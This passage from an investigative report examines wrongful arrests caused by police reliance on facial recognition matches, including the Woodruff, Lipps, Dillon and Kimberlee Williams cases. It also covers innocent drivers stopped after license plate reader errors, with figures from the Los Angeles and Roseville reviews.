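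The complaint says the teacher told officers that the thief was a former student, possibly named Terry, and named a current student who had been standing beside the thief. The detective, Donald Bussa, who also handled the Williams case, contacted neither student. He sent in a still that cut off the top of the thief's head, and the search returned Oliver. The teacher then picked Oliver, who was not the former student, from a lineup. Bussa asked for a warrant without mentioning Terry or the tattoos on Oliver's arms, which the thief did not have. Police arrested Oliver that July. In September the prosecutor and the defense lawyer compared the pictures of Oliver and the thief, saw that they showed different men, and the case ended. Comparing the pictures again can catch a false match, at least when the people doing it have reason to doubt the match.

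**Christopher Gatlin.** Two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis. A detective watched grainy video, asked around at homeless shelters and repeatedly called Feldman, who remembered almost nothing because of a brain injury, according to MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer. Months later, the detective ran a blurry still through a face search. The attacker in the still wore a hood and a surgical mask, according to Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases*. The software returned several possible matches, including Gatlin.

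Eight months after the attack, officers brought Feldman six photos. A news report in the AI Incident Database says he told them he still remembered very little, and quotes him as feeling "cornered". He discarded photos one by one until two were left, Gatlin's and another man's. Argueta and colleagues list Gatlin among the people a witness wrongly picked. Gatlin spent more than a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case. A witness who remembers almost nothing can't add much to a face search by picking a photo. The detective later acknowledged that Gatlin had no apparent ties to the scene.

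**Trevis Williams.** New York police arrested Williams in April 2025. Argueta and colleagues also list his case as a mistaken lineup pick. Yu and Wessler write that he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. A witness may be unable to notice such a difference because lineup photos usually show little more than the face, but police can check a person's height and weight.

Porcha Woodruff's case shows that a false match can pass review by several people. The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), which dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit without deciding whether the face search had tainted the lineup.

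In January 2023 a man stole a driver's car at gunpoint in Detroit, apparently with help from a woman who had spent hours with the victim. Police took a still of a woman in a hat from a gas station's video and ran a facial recognition search, which returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, and two colleagues approved the choice. The court record doesn't show how the investigator chose her.

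The next day the victim picked her from a lineup that included her 2015 mugshot. He said he recognized her from "seeing the individual in person for multiple hours", though he had told police that he had passed out and might have been drugged. Police had another lead. The man they caught driving the stolen car looked at an image of the woman, called her Trinidad and said they were Facebook friends.

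Before asking for a warrant, the detective, LaShauntia Oliver, read Woodruff's criminal history, which listed a tattoo on her upper right arm. She had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video but did not mention this in the request. The court thought the omission might have been negligent but not reckless, since the tattoo could have been faded or too small to see, although it was actually a large rose.

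Officers arrested Woodruff 18 days after the carjacking, when she was eight months pregnant. When the detective saw her, the detective realized that Woodruff was not the woman in the video. The detective told a supervisor and the magistrate and tried to reach the prosecutor, but Woodruff stayed in custody until that evening, and the charges remained in place for almost three more weeks.

Woodruff's pregnancy, Oliver's tattoos and Trevis Williams's height and weight would have been hard or impossible to see in a photo of the face. In Woodruff's case, the police erred more by not looking for anything that might rule her out than by ignoring her pregnancy.

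### "Only an investigative lead"

Police departments and vendors usually respond to such cases by saying that a match is only a lead. According to Wessler, the International Association of Chiefs of Police calls it "a strong clue, and nothing more", which officers must check against other facts. On this view, the fault lies with the detectives who failed to check the match, not with the software.

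The first part of this reply is true, and the warnings were in place in at least four of the five cases. The New Jersey State Police search request form was marked "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD, NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO MAKE AN ARREST". Detroit printed a similar warning on the report about Michael Oliver and had it in its policy by the time of the Woodruff case. Under St. Louis policy, the results were "nonscientific" and officers were not to use them as the sole basis for any decision.

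But in all five cases someone did take a further step. A witness looked at a lineup, or an officer compared the faces. A detective could honestly believe that either step satisfied the warning, because it asked for more investigation without saying what kind. The police then had two or three judgments of the same resemblance, which can look like a strong case in a warrant request.

Detroit's experience shows that extra reviewers do not solve this. After the Oliver and Robert Williams cases, a police captain said those arrests predated the department's safeguards. He said the department now used face searches only for the most violent crimes and required a second analyst and a supervisor to approve each match. The Woodruff case met all of these conditions, since it was an armed carjacking and both reviewers approved the match.

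Detroit's police chief then acknowledged that going straight from a face search to a lineup can "taint the photo lineup by presenting a person who looks most like the suspect". The department now requires independent evidence beyond the match and the lineup before an arrest. Indiana law requires independent evidence before police can hold the lineup.

It is also partly fair to blame the detectives. Witnesses picked the wrong people long before face searches existed, and Kovera cites a review in which mistaken identifications contributed to 79% of the first 200 convictions that DNA evidence overturned. A detective who ignores the name of a possible thief might have arrested the wrong person without any software. But the software adds unusually convincing wrong suspects, who are connected to the crime only by their faces.

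Simple checks could often have cleared them. Bussa could have asked the school about Terry. The Woodbridge police could have waited for the laboratory results. Woodruff's lawyers argued that a 15-minute drive to her house would have shown the detective that she was heavily pregnant, but the court found that they had cited no law requiring the detective to investigate further.

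## Arrests based on face matches supplied by outsiders

The Detroit detective who arrested Robert Williams knew who had run the search, so he could have asked the examiner about the image and the other candidates. In other cases, the match came from a neighboring police department, a private company or a stranger on an email list. The people who decided to make those arrests never saw the candidate list, and some may not have known it existed.

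### How a match loses its warnings

The person who runs a face search sees the probe image, the other candidates and the scores, and so knows the most about the search's weaknesses. A detective in another agency may receive only a name and a photo. The detective writes a summary for a prosecutor, and a judge reads a version of it without hearing from the suspect. The officers who make the arrest receive a warrant for a named person, often with no account of how police identified that person.

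By the time of the arrest, nobody present can answer the suspect's objections. When Robert Dillon protested to the deputy who came to arrest him in Florida, the deputy replied, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville," according to the amended complaint the ACLU filed for Dillon. The sheriff's office that brought Angela Lipps from Tennessee described its role in much the same way in KVRR's *Cass County Sheriff Discusses Public Backlash to Angela Lipps Situation*, saying, "We just get the warrant." These officers were doing their job, and they would arrest very few people if they released everyone who claimed to be innocent, so the identification has to be checked before a judge signs the warrant.

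### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army ID withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighboring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran the photo from a fake ID through Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos taken from the internet. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that the search pointed to someone "with similar features to Angela Lipps", a grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo police passed this on to Fargo's detectives but charged nobody in their own case because they did not have enough evidence.

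The probe image came from a fake ID, which weakened the lead further. A thief's fake ID may carry someone else's photo, so even a perfect match might not identify the thief. Police chief Dave Zibolski said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also sent in stills from the banks' cameras. Fargo finally sent the stills to North Dakota's state intelligence center in March 2026, and the center returned other potential suspects.

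Accounts of the original search still conflict. Fargo police first said that their detectives had used the state center's tool (KVRR, *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*). Lipps says in her lawsuit that the detective, Lucas Heck, received results from both the center and West Fargo (Carmenaty, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest*).

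West Fargo's rules for its software, according to the lawsuit, allowed only specially trained officers to use it and barred them from arresting anyone on a match alone. Fargo had no policy because it did not operate such a tool itself, its assistant chief told FOX 35 Orlando (*Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*). So the department that sought the arrest had no rules of its own for using a match and was not bound by West Fargo's.

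Heck compared the suspect with Lipps's social media and driver's license photos and concluded that her facial features, body type and hairstyle matched, according to Tampa Free Press' *Face of a Stranger*. Lipps alleges in her lawsuit that her build, facial features and tattoos all differed from the suspect's, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

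The charging documents said that the software had identified Lipps as the woman in the surveillance videos. That cannot be right if, as Zibolski later said, nobody had submitted the surveillance photos. The lawsuit alleges that Heck did not disclose that the result came from the fake ID, or that such a result is only an investigative lead. It also alleges that he knew Lipps lived in Tennessee and had never been to North Dakota.

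A judge signed a nationwide warrant, and on July 14 a US Marshals task force arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in jail in Tennessee and another 55 in Fargo. She got out on December 24, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts.

Police could have looked for such records before seeking the warrant, or called her and asked where she had been. Her lawyers said they had seen no sign that officers checked whether she had traveled to North Dakota, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). Living far away did not by itself clear her, since Zibolski described the fraud as the work of a large organized ring and one person from New Jersey was already in custody. But a check of this kind can reveal more when the suspect lives farther from the crime,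 because a thief who came from Tennessee would probably have left some trace of the trip, such as a plane ticket, a hotel bill or phone connections to towers in Fargo.

### The defense that a prosecutor and a judge approved

Zibolski's main defense was that other people had reviewed the case. The State's Attorney had examined the investigation and issued charges, and a judge had found probable cause, signed the warrant and authorized extradition. "This is the criminal justice system at work," he said (Coen, 2026, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*). Fargo's mayor also cited the warrant as a sign that a court had found probable cause.

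This is a fair description of the procedure, and it means the police were not the only ones at fault. A prosecutor can send a case back and ask what connects a woman in Tennessee to a bank in Fargo. But neither the prosecutor nor the judge was well placed to catch the central mistake. If the police report said that the software had matched the woman in the video, a reader could not have known that the match came from a different picture. As with the extra reviewers in Detroit, several people approved the match, but none added independent evidence.

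Zibolski soon gave up part of this defense. In Flag Family Media's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*, he said that the match was not the only basis for the case, but did not say what else there was because the investigation was still open. Days later he acknowledged errors. He said that under a new review process a supervisor might have asked for more steps before the case went to the prosecutor. He also said that Fargo would no longer use results from West Fargo's system because "we don't know how it's run or how it's overseen", which was also true when his detectives relied on it.

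In its answer to the lawsuit, the city denies all of Lipps's allegations, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### Kimberlee Williams and the email list

The agency that used Clearview in Lipps's case is known, but in Kimberlee Williams's case the police received a match without learning who had run the search. The account of Williams's case comes from Yu and Wessler, whose organization, the ACLU, represents her.

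In December 2019 and January 2020, a woman impersonated customers at SunTrust and Truist branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. An investigator at the bank sent a security camera image to Crimedex, an email list of police and private investigators across the country. Someone on the list ran the image through face recognition software and replied with the name and photo of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland.

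The bank's investigator told police in Montgomery County that the identification had been made "using facial recognition software", but not who had run the search or how. The investigator gave police in the other two counties less information, writing that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, "a suspect in" the Montgomery County investigation. "Recognized" could easily suggest that someone who knew Williams had identified her. The reference to Montgomery County also made the case look stronger, because a second police force appeared to suspect her independently, when all three counties were relying on a single search by an unknown person.

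Detectives compared the photos, thought the two women looked alike and obtained warrants. Yu and Wessler say the detectives concealed the face search from the court. That accusation fits Montgomery County best, because its police knew about the software. Detectives in the other counties may not have known, although they could have found out by asking who had recognized her.

Williams learned of the warrants on June 23, 2021, when guards at a military base in Oklahoma checked her ID while she was accompanying her daughter on a food delivery. She spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma and then in Montgomery and Prince George's counties, before the last charges were dropped. Her social media posts from the time of the thefts were tagged with locations in Oklahoma. Such tags are not conclusive, but they are easy to check. The police also had another name to investigate, because the thief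 had used a fraudulent check made out to someone with no connection to the accounts. Yu and Wessler say nobody followed it up.

Police in Reno, Nevada, relied on a private facial recognition system when they arrested Jason Killinger, a truck driver, in September 2023. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, writes that Killinger's lawsuit raises questions about officers' training and reliance on private security systems. A police department can require its own analysts to reject poor images or get a second opinion, but those rules do not bind a company's security staff. Officers who act on a company's match therefore need to check it at least as carefully as one of their own.

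### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Late on November 2, 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The rest of this account comes mainly from Dillon's amended complaint and so gives his side, although parts of it quote police notes and the warrant application.

An officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's security video. Dillon's lawyers believe, but have not yet proved, that these photos became the probe image. The suspect's face in them is small, partly in shadow and turned to one side. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures of the suspect to nearby agencies. James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran a face search and emailed him the result. O'Connell wrote in his notes that the result was "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a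 commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers.

ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (June 2026) said the search used a statewide system run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office. That system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, and at least 196 agencies could use it. The amended complaint, filed a month later, no longer names Pinellas County as a defendant. It says only that the Jacksonville office has access to several systems, including that one, which leaves some doubt about which system produced the match.

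The agencies' written policies acknowledged the limits of a match. The Jacksonville Beach policy called results "strictly investigative leads" and told officers to rely on the department's "own identity determination", without explaining what that required. Walters's email gave O'Connell a percentage, but the complaint alleges that it contained no such warning and did not mention how many other candidates the software had returned, either of which could have helped him interpret the percentage.

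O'Connell called Dillon the day he received the email. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Dillon recalls O'Connell answering that he was convinced it was Dillon. Dillon then called the police in both cities to ask about the conversation, and both told him it sounded like a hoax or a scam.

In January 2024, the restaurant's manager picked Dillon from a photo lineup and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had not watched the man approach the girl, but she had seen him in the restaurant before and called him a regular customer. That remark weakened the case against Dillon, who lived 300 miles away and was unlikely to be a regular. If she was wrong about the man being a regular, she knew him less well than she thought, which made her identification less reliable.

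O'Connell also chose to request plate reader records for Dillon's two vehicles. No reader in the county had photographed either vehicle on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This was weak evidence of innocence, since cars can be driven without passing a reader and people can travel in other cars.

The warrant application included the 93 percent figure and the manager's pick. It said she had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology", as though these were two separate identifications. According to the complaint, the application left out the plate reader results, the manager's remark about a regular customer, the distance to Dillon's home, his denial and the quality of the image. A judge signed the warrant on August 1, 2024. A deputy arrested Dillon on August 26, and Dillon spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the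 charges in October.

O'Connell could easily have checked the match in several ways at the restaurant. A regular customer should appear in older security video, perhaps more clearly. The suspect had not ordered at the counter, so his lawyers think he probably used the company's app, which would have linked the order to a phone number, email address or payment card. O'Connell could also have looked for the scar in the original video.

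Each agency later put responsibility on someone else. Jacksonville Beach police said whether to go ahead with a warrant was "solely" the prosecutors' decision. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose own sergeant had supplied the match, said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas sheriff's office said the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to rely on the match.

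### What judges are not told

Police may leave a face search out of what they tell a judge, as Yu and Wessler say they did with Kimberlee Williams, or mention the match without disclosing its weaknesses, as the lawsuits allege they did with Lipps and Dillon. Mentioning only the match can do more harm than leaving it out, because a judge who reads only that a witness picked someone from a lineup may ask how the police found that person, while one who also reads "93% match" may see no need to ask.

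Police can argue that a warrant application doesn't need to mention the face recognition search. If a match is only a lead, like an anonymous tip, the case for an arrest should rest on the evidence gathered afterward, which a judge can assess without knowing about the lead. This is reasonable when the later evidence is a fingerprint or stolen goods in the suspect's garage, but not when it is a lineup or an officer's comparison of two photos, because neither is independent of the search. A judge who doesn't know about the search will give them too much weight.

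Defendants have trouble challenging a search even when they know about it. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch for selling $50 worth of crack cocaine after a search in the Pinellas system. Dillon's complaint says that the software had assigned the result low confidence, but that an analyst still sent Lynch's photo and criminal history to officers as the likely seller. Lynch maintained that the match was false but, according to the complaint, could not get enough information before trial to contest it. Whether Lynch was the seller remains in dispute, so his case is not a confirmed error.

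According to A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026), Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU says that police often do not tell judges or defense lawyers about face searches, and that the list of known wrongful arrests is therefore a massive undercount. Wessler has litigated these cases for years, but he also campaigns for a ban, and there is no systematic count to check his estimate against. Still, his reasoning is sound, because a defendant who never learns that software suggested the name will blame the witness or the detective, and the case will not appear on any list of face search errors.

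### Why extradition prolongs detention

A person arrested on another state's warrant usually has to wait in a local jail for that state to collect them. The local court does not try the charges. It can check that the prisoner is the person named in the warrant, but this does not help someone like Lipps, because the warrant named her correctly and the mistake was in the investigation that identified her. She could agree to go to North Dakota or contest the extradition, but contesting it might mean a longer stay in the local jail.

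Fargo police published a timeline of the case, which Coen reproduces. It allows a breakdown of the 163 days that Lipps spent in jail.

| Dates in 2025 | Stage | Days |
|---|---|---|
| July 14 to October 20 | In Tennessee, until North Dakota learned that she had waived extradition | 98 |
| October 20 to 30 | In Tennessee, awaiting transport | 10 |
| October 30 to December 5 | In Fargo, before police there say they knew | 36 |
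| December 5 to 12 | In Fargo, before her lawyer told the prosecutor about evidence that might clear her | 7 |
| December 12 to 24 | In Fargo, while officials considered it | 12 |

151 of the 163 days passed before Lipps's lawyer took this evidence to the prosecutor. Officials then took 12 days to interview her, agree to dismiss the charges and release her. The evidence had existed all along, but it was in Tennessee, and the officials who could drop the case were in North Dakota. She also could not pay her $100,000 bond.

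The false match may not have caused all of Lipps's first 108 days in custody. Her own lawsuit says that Tennessee held her while it resolved alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated case. FindLaw attributes the wait to her attempt to fight extradition. Fargo police said they could not determine which explanation was correct. Neither explains the weeks she spent in jail in Fargo, where she was held only on the bank fraud charges.

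Zibolski blamed those weeks on poor communication. The county jail tells the prosecutor when someone arrives on a warrant, but not the police who investigated the case. He said his department could have resolved the matter sooner with earlier notice. However, an email shows that six Fargo detectives received notice of the arrest in July, according to Kramer in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*. If they read it, they had almost five months to call the jail.

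Charges in several places can make the wait longer. After Oklahoma handed over Kimberlee Williams, two Maryland counties jailed her in turn. Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, was extradited to Jacksonville over a car theft and spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. According to Dillon's complaint, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office relied on a false match in that case too. Georgia police arrested Randal Quran Reid in November 2022 on a warrant from Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, a state he had never visited. According to Yu and Wessler, police do not appear to have checked whether he could have been there at the time of the crime.

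Dillon also lived hundreds of miles from the crime, but in the same state, and he was out on bond the next day. We can't tell from these two cases how much extradition mattered, because the charges and bond amounts also differed and Lipps had a probation case. People can also be detained for a long time without extradition. Christopher Gatlin, for example, spent a year in jail near St. Louis. But a match from a nationwide gallery is more likely to point to someone in another state, and if it is wrong, that person may spend months in jail before anyone checks where they were at the time of the crime.

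## How license plate readers lead to stops of innocent drivers

A plate reader can send officers after a car within minutes, and they often approach it expecting a dangerous criminal. An arrest based on a false face match usually comes weeks or months later. Plate reader errors should be easier to catch, though, because checking a plate's characters is simpler than judging whether two similar faces belong to the same person.

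### From photo to stop

Plate readers usually record other details along with the plate. San Diego's Flock cameras, mounted on streetlights at 500 locations, also record the time and place, and sometimes the car's make, model and color (City of San Diego, 2025). When the software converts the plate to text, it can get a letter, a number or the state of registration wrong. If the text matches a hot list entry, a camera in a patrol car alerts the officers inside, while a pole-mounted camera alerts the department, and officers then have to find the car.

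People add and remove hot list entries, and the rules differ by list. Los Angeles police use three lists, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General. Entries on the state's list stay until the agency that made them removes them, and the county sheriff's entries don't expire either. Manual entries on the police department's own list expire after three days. Expiration limits how long a mistake can last, but officers who still want the car have to enter it again.

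Police can stop an innocent driver because the software misread the plate or because the plate should not have been on the hot list. They can also search the stored images for a car that fits a description, without using the hot list, and stop the driver of a similar one.

### Misread plates

In April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, read a 7 on Brandon Upchurch's license plate as a 2, and the system flagged his truck as stolen. Officer Adrian Wilson warned that he would use his police dog if Upchurch didn't get on the ground. The dog then attacked and injured Upchurch, according to Briefly's *A $7.5 billion cop-tech darling runs headfirst into human consequences*. Police arrested him for obstructing official business, among other charges, and held him for several hours. The obstruction charge resulted from the stop itself, not from a stolen truck. Da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death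 Trap* reports that Upchurch later received $35,000 in a settlement.

The software often confuses characters that look alike, such as 2 and 7 or the letter O and a zero. Dirt and license plate frames can hide part of a character. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* also lists glare and misaligned cameras as causes. In Española, New Mexico, a reader misread the 2 at the end of a plate as a 7, and officers handcuffed a 12-year-old whose older sister was driving. In Morristown, Tennessee, officers held two grandparents at gunpoint because of a misread O while their three-year-old granddaughter watched from the car.

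Software can also read every character correctly and still match the plate to the wrong vehicle. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police stopped a mother and her family at gunpoint and made them lie face down on hot pavement. CBS News reports that police had matched the family's Colorado plate to a stolen motorcycle registered in Montana, which suggests that the error was in the state, not the characters. The family was in a minivan, so officers who knew the alert was for a motorcycle had a second reason to doubt it. The Institute for Justice, however, lists the stop as the result of a misread plate.

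### Wrong entries on the hot list

Officers pulled Amber Newell over at gunpoint on Interstate 94 because Milwaukee police had failed to remove her vehicle from the Flock database after a homicide investigation, according to WTXL's *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop* (2026). The station says she lost two jobs because of the stop. The system found a car that police had told it to look for, and nothing in the station's account suggests that the camera misread anything, although its summary attributes the stop to "a Flock camera error".

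Rental cars are especially prone to mistaken stops. After police recover a stolen car, the company may rent it out again while its plate is still on the hot list. In California in 2018, officers held Brian Hofer and his younger brother at gunpoint after this happened with their rental car. Two women in Greenville, South Carolina, had a similar experience in 2022. A renter is unlikely to know that the car was stolen, and can't show officers a registration in their own name.

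Other entries are wrong from the start. Between August 2025 and April 2026, police in three Colorado communities mistakenly put innocent drivers' plates on a Flock hot list, and officers pulled each driver over repeatedly. A wrong entry can trigger an alert at every camera that checks the list, while a misread may happen only at one badly placed camera. The driver cannot remove the entry.

### What went wrong in Joel Feder's stop

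In June 2026, four police cars boxed in Joel Feder, a car journalist, and his wife in a parking lot in Plymouth, Minnesota. Feder was testing a Range Rover that police had been tracking with Flock cameras for days. Accounts of the cause differ. Hoggard (2026), in *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*, blamed the camera, and the Institute for Justice lists the stop as a misread. Feder (2026), in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates*, traced the stop to a data-entry error in California.

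The police report, which Feder published, shows that the stop began with an incorrect entry for a plate that nobody had stolen. Jaguar Land Rover had lost a New Jersey plate, 34 03 DTM, during a photo shoot in Los Angeles and had to report it. But the police wrote that "the plate was reported as NJ 34DTM", without the two middle digits. Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM. The report does not establish whether the company or the police dropped the digits.

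The camera may also have misread the plate. New Jersey prints the middle digits of these plates in small type, and Feder believes the software didn't register them. But a Flock representative, quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026), said the system would have sent the alert even if the digits had been full size. It looks for the hot list's characters anywhere in the plate, because witnesses often remember only part of a plate and police want an alert for any car that fits.

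Flock therefore says its system worked correctly. That is true only in the limited sense that the system did what it was configured to do, as King said of the face search in the Robert Williams case. A rule made for half-remembered plates works badly when an agency thinks it has entered the whole plate. In this case it turned one typing error into alerts for a group of similar plates. An officer told Feder that police were tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week. In Nebraska, police stopped another journalist, Tim Esterdahl, in a Range Rover with a different fleet plate. His account, Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026), traces the alert to the same shortened entry.

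The Plymouth officers had several days to catch the error. Feder says the photo in their Flock app clearly showed 34 10 DTM, which has two more digits than the entry they were acting on. After they realized the mistake, they couldn't correct an entry made in Los Angeles, so they told Feder to drive straight home and leave the car there in case police in the next town stopped him too.

### Searches that find a similar car

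In November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. They had no plate number, so they used Flock's "vehicle signature" feature, which identifies cars by details such as make, model and color. It found a red Alfa Romeo, and police arrested all three people in it. One of them, Hugo Parra, spent nearly a month in jail.

Police arrested Parra using a camera's record of a car that was not the suspect's. According to Landes, in *When Flock Cameras Become Judge and Jury*, the camera recorded the car 23 seconds after the chase of the real suspect ended, and the record put Parra five miles from the crime scene. If the chase ended near the scene, the suspect's car would have had to travel at about 780 miles an hour to reach the camera by then. The record was therefore good evidence that Parra was innocent, because it gave a time and a place as well as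 a picture.

Four people on the Institute for Justice's list, including Parra, spent more than a week in jail after police connected them with crimes that someone else had committed. Lindsey Isaacs, the Dodge Durango driver, spent 13 days in jail in Florida. Ladavius McNair spent 30 days in jail after police in Atlanta took him for the suspect in a road rage shooting. Maurice Walters spent 12 days in jail in Florida because police confused his car with one from an earlier chase.

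These errors can take longer to correct than a false report of a stolen car. At the roadside, officers can often determine whether a car is stolen by checking its plate, registration and vehicle identification number. Those checks would not have cleared Isaacs, because nobody disputed that the Durango was hers. She needed evidence of where she and the car had been at the time of the crash, and she needed a lawyer to get her released.

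### The Los Angeles audit

The Inspector General in Los Angeles examined plate reader use in August and September 2025. The outcomes cover only alerts from the cameras inside patrol cars.

| What the Inspector General counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Plate reads by all of the department's cameras | 210,568,103 |
| Different plates that triggered in-car alerts | 5,911 |
| Alerts that officers confirmed as correct reads, for cars that were not stolen | 161 |
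| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Arrests | 74, from 68 stops |
| High-risk stops among those 68 | 46 |

The Inspector General did not count how many of the 161 alerts led to stops, and wrote only that "subsequent investigations" found that the cars were not stolen. Such an investigation might be a gunpoint stop, a check of the records, or a look at a parked car. Some of the alerts very probably did lead to stops, but nobody has published the number. Press accounts often treat all 161 as stops. 404 Media reported that police had pulled over 161 innocent people, and TechSpot wrote much the same. Biometric Update correctly described them as alerts that officers had confirmed as matches.

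The number of innocent drivers stopped because of plate readers in those two months could also be higher than 161. The roof-mounted cameras on about 140 patrol cars do not record what officers did after an alert. The in-car system does, but it records "no action taken" if an officer selects nothing. Some of the 4,575 alerts with that label may have led to stops that officers never logged. The Inspector General also found 1,182 alerts with an inaccurate outcome, often because several patrol cars had recorded the same incident. The categories must overlap, since they add up to more than the 5,911 plates. The Inspector General warned that the data were neither complete nor accurate, and recommended a standard way to record stops that begin with an alert.

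It is more useful to compare the 161 confirmed alerts for cars that weren't stolen with the 337 recoveries than with the 210 million reads. Police recovered about two stolen cars for every one of these false alerts, which make up about 32% of the two groups combined. This figure is rough because it mixes alerts with vehicles and depends on what officers chose to record. Dividing 161 by 210 million would not give a meaningful error rate, because the reads come from all the cameras and the alerts from only some of them, and nearly all of the reads were of cars that nobody was looking for.

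The Los Angeles Police Department said such errors usually come from delays outside its control, such as when another agency or an owner is slow to clear a plate, according to 404 Media. That is partly fair, because the department can remove only its own entries from the state's list. But officers can ask another agency whether it still wants a car before they stop it.

Officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrests, or about two-thirds. The Inspector General doesn't give a comparable figure for stops of innocent drivers. Officers don't know in advance which drivers are innocent, so some innocent drivers probably faced the same tactics.

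### Error rates in Roseville and Oak Park

Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 Flock alerts for stolen or felony vehicles from 2023 and 2024 and found that the cameras had misread the plate in 1,011 of them, or 71%. That figure excludes plates that were read correctly but should not have been on the list, which Los Angeles counted, so the other 416 alerts may include some of those errors.

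The 71% figure covers only plates that triggered an alert, not all the plates the cameras read. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* wrongly puts the cameras' overall success rate at 29%, and Carscoops' *This City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong 7 Out Of 10* (2026) makes the same mistake in its title. Wanted cars are rare and the software can misread any car's plate, so even a fairly accurate reader can produce mostly false alerts, as the base-rate example near the start of this report showed.

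Flock blamed the setup, saying that Roseville had asked for rear-facing cameras, mounted higher and farther from traffic than usual, and was using older hardware. The direction of the cameras can't be the whole explanation, since San Diego's cameras also photograph rear plates. Height, distance and age could well matter. But emails obtained by Business Insider and described by Carscoops show that Flock was also trying to fix the software. A Flock product manager told Roseville police that he was "writing code as we speak".

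The cameras also misread the same drivers' plates repeatedly. They read a 9 as an 8 on one driver's plate at least six times, and a police supervisor joked about having memorized the plate. A driver whose plate differs from a stolen car's by one similar-looking character can expect repeated errors until police find the stolen car.

None of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest, according to the Roseville Police Department. That is the department's own claim about its own officers, but its written procedure makes it plausible:

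- A dispatcher compares the photo with the plate on the hot list and asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the car.
- Officers look for the car, read the actual plate with their own eyes, and repeat it aloud to the dispatcher.
- They may stop the car only after the department confirms that there is still an active violation connected with it.

In Oak Park, Illinois, a third or more of the traffic stops that began with a Flock alert in a typical reporting period ended with police releasing the driver because of problems with the data. This figure comes from the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The institute found no other place that regularly publishes such errors. It doesn't say how many stops there were, so the figure could represent only a handful of drivers. It is the only one of these figures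 that describes stops rather than alerts, and it is close to the kind of hit rate that Justice Kagan said a defendant could use to challenge a stop.

### The Institute for Justice count

There is no national record of wrongful stops. The best available list comes from the Institute for Justice, which opposes the cameras and represents residents of San Jose, California, and Norfolk, Virginia, in lawsuits over their cities' plate readers. It searched news reports and court records and found 27 cases since 2018, most of them after 2022, in which a mistake by a plate reader or its users led police to an innocent person. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at someone before they realized the mistake. About a third of the mistakes were machine errors, and the rest were human errors.

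The institute has an interest in finding many cases, but its conclusion that people made most of the mistakes doesn't particularly help a campaign against cameras. That conclusion also fits the Los Angeles audit, where the cameras read the plates correctly but the records were wrong. The institute built partly on earlier work by CBS News, which had verified more than a dozen wrongful stops, so the two counts aren't independent.

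Its list had grown to 37 entries by September 2026, but the two-thirds and one-third figures cover only the original 27. One of the 37 is the Roseville review, in which police say they stopped nobody. The short descriptions of 17 entries mention guns pointed or drawn. Other descriptions may leave guns out. Feder's, for example, mentions none, though he says the officers had their hands on their guns.

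News outlets favor dramatic cases, so we can't tell from either share how often a wrongful stop involves guns, and the true number of wrongful stops is surely far higher than 27 or 37. The institute also left out patrol-car cameras, so its list would not include a stop that began with one of the in-car alerts in Los Angeles.

### Does a 93% capture rate mean a billion misreads?

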